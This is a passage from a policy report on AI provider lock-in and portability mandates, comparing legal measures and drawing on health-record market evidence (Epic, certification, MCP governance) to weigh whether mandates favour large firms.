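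Such a rule could indirectly give deployers an export right. If a provider displayed the hospital's stored prompts and test cases on a web page but offered no export button, the hospital's agent could copy them one by one, and the provider could not block the agent merely to keep a customer. But platforms have reasonable objections. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. A hospital would also have to make sure that an agent with access to patients' notes didn't send the notes elsewhere.

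State legislatures might act sooner than Congress. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Are Charting a Path to Lock Users in for Life* (2025), Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier urged states to require "free and frictionless movement from one model to another". They worried mainly about chatbots that remember a person's health, work and love life for years. They want lawmakers to set the goal without specifying the technical means. This avoids fixing technical rules while the technology is immature, but it could leave each provider with its own export format, as the American health-record rules did.

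Existing state laws cover only part of this. Privacy laws in California, Virginia and many other states let individuals get a portable copy of their personal data, much as Article 20 of the GDPR does. Utah's Digital Choice Act, signed in 2025 and effective July 2026, also requires interoperability, but only for social media. None of these laws gives a hospital the right to move its prompts and logs from one AI provider to another. Pattison and colleagues knew of no state legislation on AI agents.

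### The AI neutrality proposal

In January 2026, Ramzanali and Rajan proposed an AI neutrality rule aimed directly at foundation models, with sample text for a bill. The bill would ban unreasonable discrimination between similar customers and forbid providers to charge for switching models or for using several at once. The ban on charges is stricter than the Data Act, which still allows some charges for parallel use. Providers also could not use a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer, and would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service.

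The bill would help a customer like Windsurf, which had five days' notice before it lost access to Claude. A court would still have to decide whether Windsurf, which OpenAI was about to buy, was "similarly situated" to other makers of coding tools. Ramzanali and Rajan think the rule would have protected Windsurf, but Anthropic could have argued that it was treating a competitor differently from an ordinary customer.

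The hospital would benefit less. The bill covers discrimination in which model versions customers can use, so a provider could not unreasonably keep an old version for a favoured customer while withdrawing it from similar hospitals. The provider could still withdraw the version from everyone at once. The bill does not require providers to export data, give notice of a model's retirement or admit an auditor.

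The drafting also needs work. The sample bill defines a foundation model as a component that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to produce outputs from inputs. Read literally, that definition includes Epic's sepsis model and perhaps a spreadsheet. It also sets no minimum size, so a startup with ten customers would have to follow the same rules as Google. One clause bans bundling a model with any product the model doesn't need to work. This could stop a health record vendor from including its own AI summaries in the price of its software, even though some hospitals might prefer to buy them together.

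Ramzanali and Rajan describe four routes to neutrality: an act of Congress, a rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a remedy in an antitrust case, or a voluntary promise by providers. They prefer Congress because an FTC rule would surely end up in court and companies have little reason to restrain themselves. Pattison and colleagues note that appeals courts struck down major FTC rules in 2025, which supports the concern about an FTC rule. They add that American antitrust law generally imposes no duty to help a competitor. The sample bill is still a proposal and leaves open who would enforce it.

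### How the measures compare

The scores below are judgements of how much each measure would help a deployer like the hospital, if the measure applied to it. For switching, auditing and oversight, 0 means no real help, 1 means slight or indirect help, 2 means substantial help with part of the problem, and 3 would mean the measure solved most of the problem. Proposals get the score they would deserve if adopted as written. For enforcement, 0 means there is no duty yet to enforce against AI providers, 1 means a duty exists but enforcement is weak or uncertain, 2 means a regulator has clear powers, and 3 means it has used them effectively.

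| Measure and status in December 2026 | Switching | Auditing | Oversight | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act, Chapter VI: in force, but its application to model APIs is unsettled | 2: export, time limits and no switching charges from January 2027 | 1: the deployer can pass its logs to an auditor | 1: exported logs and settings | 1: little sign of action by national regulators |
| Android decision: binding, with deadlines in 2027 and 2028 | 0: opens phones to assistants, leaves hosted models alone | 0 | 0 | 2: the Commission monitors Google and can open a case |
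| EU AI Act, documentation for builders: in force for new models | 1: informs the choice of model | 1: gives auditors statements to check | 1: describes known limitations | 2: the Commission can fine providers |
| US procurement memorandum: issued April 2025, for federal agencies only | 2: portability terms in contracts | 0 | 1: contracts can require knowledge transfer | 1: depends on each agency's contract |
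| ACCESS Act: a bill | 0: aimed at users of large platforms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI AGENT Act: a discussion draft | 1: an agent might retrieve stored material | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State portability laws: in force for personal data, with Utah's law on social media | 0: no rights for an organisation's prompts or logs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI neutrality: a proposal with sample text | 1: no switching fees or unreasonable refusals | 0 | 0 | 0 |

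## Evidence on whether mandates favour the largest firms

Critics of mandates worry that rules covering firms of every size, like those in the sample AI neutrality bill, end up protecting the firms lawmakers meant to restrain. This could happen in four main ways. Compliance may cost every company about the same amount, which burdens small ones most. Certification may delay newcomers or keep them out. The largest firms may control the standard that everyone must follow. And a legal standard may lock in an early design, which benefits companies that have already built their products around it.

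American health-record software provides the most evidence, because federal certification began in 2010 and the market has become far more concentrated since.

### How Epic came to lead the hospital market

*A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) traces Epic's growth up to 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems* gives figures from the research firm KLAS for the end of 2025. The last column of the table shows the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, on which a monopoly scores 10,000. In 2018 American competition authorities regarded a market scoring above 2,500 as highly concentrated.

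| Date | Epic's share of hospitals | Epic's share of beds | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | – | 20.6% | 1,452 |
| About 2016 | 24.8% | – | About 1,900 |
| 2018 | – | 46.5% | Over 2,500 |
| 2024 | 42.3% | 54.9% | – |
| End of 2025 | 43.7% | 56.9% | About 2,700 |

The 2016 row covers the 2,362 hospitals in *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds*. The index values for 2016 and 2025 are rough calculations from vendors' shares of hospitals, so they may not be strictly comparable with the other two. At the end of 2025, Oracle Health (formerly Cerner) had 21.9% of hospitals and Meditech 14.7%, so three vendors served about 80%.

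The number of vendors is a misleading measure of market concentration. *Consolidation and other insights from the 2014 Meaningful Use EHR Market Share* (2014) reports that the number of vendors whose customers had met the subsidy rules grew by 25% in a year. The hospitals in the 2016 sample used 165 vendors, but the four largest vendors served 84% of those hospitals. By 2025, KLAS Research could confirm new hospital purchases from only five vendors, according to its report *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases*.

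Epic's share of beds rose by 26 percentage points between 2012 and 2018. The information-blocking rules did not apply until 2021, so they cannot explain that rise. The subsidies and certification are more plausible causes, but Epic was already growing quickly before them. It won a $1.8 billion contract with the health system Kaiser Permanente in 2003, and its share of beds was below 5% in 2005. Epic kept growing after the information-blocking rules took effect, and had its largest net gain in 2024, when it added 176 hospitals. It might have grown even faster without the rules.

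Abulibdeh and colleagues think the subsidies helped Epic in two ways. Tight deadlines favoured vendors with experience of large installations. Early certification was also so lenient that weak products passed, and hospitals later moved to vendors whose products worked better. If this is right, lenient certification helped the largest firm, whereas the usual worry is that strict certification keeps new firms out.

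Network effects probably explain much of Epic's growth. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite research in which sites with the same vendor scored 0.68 for interoperability, compared with 0.22 for sites with different vendors. Hospital leaders who bought systems in 2025 told KLAS that they wanted to exchange data easily with regional partners. More than 90% of medical students and residents train on Epic, so a hospital that chooses it has less training to do. Hospital mergers also helped, because a merged group often wants one system for all its sites.

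Product quality relative to the alternatives also matters. Epic's recent gains came mainly from Oracle Health, whose system scored lowest in KLAS's rankings among large, midsize and small organisations. Epic's European record is much worse. In Finland fewer than 10% of clinicians agreed that its system improved the quality of care, and projects in Norway, Denmark and Britain also had serious problems. But large installations often go badly regardless of supplier, and Epic had designed its product for American hospitals.

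The export rules have not made leaving easy. Fierce Healthcare reports that 35% of sampled Oracle Health customers said either that they might leave or that they "want to leave but can't". By then, vendors had been required to offer a full export function for about two years. The article doesn't give those customers' reasons, but cost is an obvious one. Abulibdeh and colleagues put a large health system's migration costs at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Their main example is a Boston health system that budgeted $600 million to move to Epic and spent $1.2 billion, which suggests that changing systems is expensive whether a customer is moving to Epic or away from it.

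A well-enforced mandate might help smaller vendors. ONC's *Updated Insights on Hospital Leaders' Perceptions of Information Blocking* (2023) found that hospitals using developers with smaller national market shares were more likely to say they perceived blocking in a survey from April to June 2021, just as the rules began to apply. Large vendors may have treated these hospitals worse, or the smaller vendors' software may have been less capable. If large vendors were responsible, stopping the blocking would most help the customers of their smaller competitors. But enforcement relies heavily on complaints, and in 2022 only 1% of hospital leaders said that their hospital had reported perceived blocking through ONC's portal. Another 26% had experienced it but rarely or never reported it.

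### What compliance costs a small firm

HTI-5, the October 2026 rule that removes 14 of ONC's 60 certification criteria, gives a rough idea of what such requirements cost. ONC expects it to save developers about $1.55 billion, which Pennic explains is the present value of $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7%.

ONC estimated that its original proposal would save 1.4 million hours in the first year, or up to 4,000 hours per developer on average, which implies about 350 developers. Split equally, the $108.1 million would save each developer roughly $309,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company with sales of $3 million, but only 0.006% for Epic, whose revenue was $4.9 billion in 2023. A small developer would probably save less than the average because it has fewer certified functions. But even a tenth of the average saving would be 1% of the smaller company's revenue, still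 a far heavier burden relative to its size than Epic's.

The number of criteria is a poor measure of the burden. ONC first proposed to remove more than half of them, with estimated savings of $1.53 billion, according to eCQI Resource Center's *HHS Releases the HTI-5 Proposed Rule*. The final rule removes far fewer, but its estimated savings are slightly larger. Either a few requirements accounted for most of the cost, or ONC changed its estimation method. If a few requirements did account for most of the cost, regulators can spare small firms most of the expense without abandoning the programme. For AI, a duty to hand over prompts and logs as text files would probably cost much less than a duty to maintain detailed documentation for every model.

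ONC predicts that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give hospitals more choice. This can't be tested yet because HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026. A rise in newly certified developers in 2027 and 2028 would support the prediction, but only if hospitals also bought their products. The EHR Association, which represents established vendors, welcomed several of the changes. This suggests that its members see the requirements more as a burden than as protection from newcomers, though the largest vendors may see them differently.

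Studies of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, offer stronger evidence that regulation can favour large firms. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for tools such as advertising and visitor counting. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration rose by 17%, mainly because the relative shares of Google and Facebook increased.

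A large company can gain share this way without gaining customers. Suppose Google supplies 50 of the 100 tools on a group of websites, and the websites drop 15 tools made by small companies. Google's 50 tools now make up 59% of the total instead of 50%. In the study, the overall effect on concentration disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely, persisted.

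Newcomers may have suffered more lasting harm. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, finds that the law led about a third of available apps to leave Google's app store and that entry of new apps fell by half. The fall in entry is stronger evidence of harm than the exits, since some of the apps that left may have been of little value.

Both studies measure the effect of the whole GDPR, including its consent rules, restrictions on sharing data and large fines. A website might have dropped a small advertising company for fear of being fined over that company's mistakes, which has nothing to do with data portability. The studies therefore show what a broad data law can do to small firms, but they are almost no evidence of what a portability rule would do on its own.

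### Certification by a regulator or by a competitor

Certification can also take up a company's time. In 2017, as a new edition of the American requirements approached, Healthcare IT News' *Epic, Allscripts only big-name EHRs certified for 2015 edition* reported that most well-known vendors were not ready. HIMSS, the health technology association, asked the government for a six-month delay. A vendor that missed the deadline risked losing customers who needed certified software for federal payments.

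Large companies were not always ready. McKesson, a very large company, had certified its laboratory software but not its record system. Allscripts certified early but still sold its hospital record business in 2022. The delay seems to have been a real burden, but it probably does little to explain Epic's success.

The European Union is about to introduce a stricter mandate. The European Health Data Space, a regulation adopted in 2025, will require vendors to demonstrate interoperability in regulated tests before they can sell a record system in the EU. Abulibdeh and colleagues support the aim but warn that the tests may become a barrier for smaller vendors. Implementation runs from 2027 to 2030, so there is no evidence yet on which effect will be larger.

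On Android, a rival AI assistant may need to be certified by Google-approved third parties under a scheme that Google runs. Screening makes sense for security, because an attacker could misuse an assistant that operates other apps. Google also knows Android's weaknesses better than any outsider, and users would probably blame it for a serious breach.

However, Google's incentives favour excessive caution. It would share the blame for any dangerous assistant it admitted, whereas refusing a safe one would hurt the entrant and its would-be users and leave Gemini with one fewer competitor. Google could therefore make its requirements too strict even if everyone at the company acted in good faith. A three-month appeal would use up a quarter of the remaining time of a startup with enough money for 12 months, but the delay would hardly affect Google.

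Particle Health describes a similar danger for entrants in its suit against Epic. It alleges that Epic cut off Particle's customers' access to records for more than six months and made baseless security complaints about Particle. Epic denies wrongdoing.

An independent certifier with no competing product could run the same security tests. If Google keeps running them, it could reduce the suspicion by putting Gemini through the same tests and publishing how many applicants it refuses and how long each decision takes. Google could still suspend an assistant in an emergency if an outside body reviewed the suspension within days. No one will be able to compare entrants' waiting times until some time after applications open in May 2027.

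### Who controls the standard

Epic's growth has allowed it to shape technical standards for health records, according to TechTarget's *Epic controls 42% of the US EHR market*. Zachary Tisch, a consultant quoted in the article, argues that the consistency Epic has enforced helps newcomers, because many hospitals can then easily install the same new tool. This is plausible for companies that sell additions to Epic's software, but a company that wants to replace Epic benefits much less from a standard built around Epic's product.

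Control over AI standards is more widely shared. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) but gave it in December 2025 to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Google had given its Agent2Agent protocol to the Linux Foundation six months earlier.

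The Agentic AI Foundation's board controls its budget and decides which projects to admit, while MCP's maintainers keep control of the technical design. When Anthropic transferred MCP to the foundation, the rules let two lead maintainers, who had created the protocol at Anthropic, veto other maintainers' decisions. Anthropic therefore gave up ownership without immediately losing its influence over the design.

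This arrangement makes it hard for one company to charge for MCP or shut out a competitor, since the specification is public and anyone may copy the code. It offers less protection if the largest companies share an interest. For example, none of them gains much from a standard way to move a customer's stored memory to a competitor, and hospitals have no automatic say in whether MCP gets one. Dissatisfied users could publish their own version, but it would be of little use unless the leading AI applications supported it. There is no clear evidence that the companies have blocked a standard for moving memory, which may just be difficult to design.

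Who governs these protocols will matter more if governments start to require them. In HTI-5, ONC mentions MCP as a newer standard that developers could combine with FHIR, the standard for exchanging health records. HTI-5 does not require anyone to use MCP. If a later rule did, record vendors would have to follow technical decisions made largely by people at AI companies.

### How a protocol can create lock-in

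An open protocol can tie customers to one company if that company adds features that others don't support. In October 2025 OpenAI released a toolkit for building apps inside ChatGPT, which used MCP to connect the apps but OpenAI's own method to display buttons and forms. A hospital that used this method to build a screen for approving medication changes could not have moved the screen directly to Claude. The incompatibility was brief because Anthropic and OpenAI backed a shared extension for such displays the following month. Their cooperation was voluntary, and a company with a larger lead might have had less reason to agree.

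Customers can also become dependent on the protocol itself. Suppose the hospital has connected 12 of its systems through MCP and each connection took two weeks of work. It can keep all 12 when it moves between AI providers that support MCP, but switching to a better protocol would take another 24 weeks. If every hospital waits for others to move first, an inferior protocol may survive, as Farrell and Saloner's theory of standards predicts. For the hospital this is still better than depending on one provider, as long as several providers support MCP and nobody can charge for its use.

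A law that required MCP would make the problem worse, because the protocol is still changing. The first version came out in November 2024, and the maintainers replaced its method for connecting to remote servers in March 2025, so a law that copied the first version would have been out of date within four months. The March version also let programs send several requests in one batch, but the maintainers removed that feature in June.

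Standards for health records have changed much more slowly. ONC adopted the current format for patient summaries in 2012, before FHIR was available. HTI-5 removes many older requirements that don't use FHIR, but Pennic reports that it keeps the summary format for several more years. Hospitals still depend on these summaries, so dropping the format suddenly could disrupt care. But keeping it burdens newcomers more than established vendors, which built support for it years ago, because a newcomer must build that support as well as a FHIR interface.

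Legislators can avoid much of this by specifying what a customer must receive, such as the fields in each log entry, instead of how software must send it. The new provider may then have to translate an unfamiliar format, as happens with exported patient records, but AI logs should be easier to translate.

### Designs that limit the advantage of size

| Design | Problem it addresses | Example | Main weakness |
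|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Fixed costs | Britain's open banking order | Customers of exempt firms lose protection |
| Neutral standards body | Control by one firm | The Linux Foundation's role in MCP | Large members may still dominate |
| Free reference software | Cost of compliance and testing | ONC's Inferno test tool | Somebody must maintain it |
| Review date | Outdated designs | Reviews of the Digital Markets Act every three years | Incumbents can lobby at each review |

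A size threshold is the most direct way to deal with fixed costs, and it puts the duty on the firms that have most to lose from compatibility. Britain's competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to build and pay for a common open banking system, which smaller banks and fintechs could then use. Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest a similar rule for health records, which would make participation in the national exchange framework, TEFCA, compulsory for vendors above a certain market share.

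The threshold for a mandate should be based on customer spending, which would be a better measure of dependence than the number of users. The Digital Markets Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, but an AI company could be essential to thousands of hospitals without having that many consumers. A threshold that covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would reach 88% of spending on model APIs, according to an estimate that Ramzanali and Rajan cite, and would exempt every startup.

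Exempting small firms can leave their customers without a way to export their data. A rule for American health records that covered only vendors with at least 20% of hospitals would apply to Epic and Oracle Health but miss the vendors of about a third of hospitals. Small vendors are also more likely to close or sell their business, which is when a customer most needs its data. A better rule would require a basic export from every firm and reserve expensive duties, such as live interfaces with guaranteed performance, for the largest.

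A neutral standards body works better if its rules limit what large members can do, for example by capping each company's votes and reserving seats for deployers and small developers. The body would probably need to fund the participation of those who hold the reserved seats, because they would have little influence if they had to work unpaid alongside full-time staff from Google or Microsoft.

Free reference software can lower costs for small firms without exempting them from a mandate. ONC offers Inferno, an open-source tool that lets developers test a FHIR interface before they apply for certification. An AI regulator could publish a program that turns a provider's logs into a standard export file. A startup with ten customers would then need to install and adapt the program instead of writing its own. But a security flaw in shared software could affect every company that used it, so the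 regulator would have to keep paying for maintenance long after launch.

Review dates make it easier to drop a failed requirement, but they also give established firms another chance to influence the rules. In 2026 ONC postponed changes to the information-blocking ban after vendors objected, and it abolished the AI model cards without a good study of their use. A mandate with a fixed review date should therefore include funding to collect evidence from the start, including how many new firms enter, what compliance costs them and how many customers switch.
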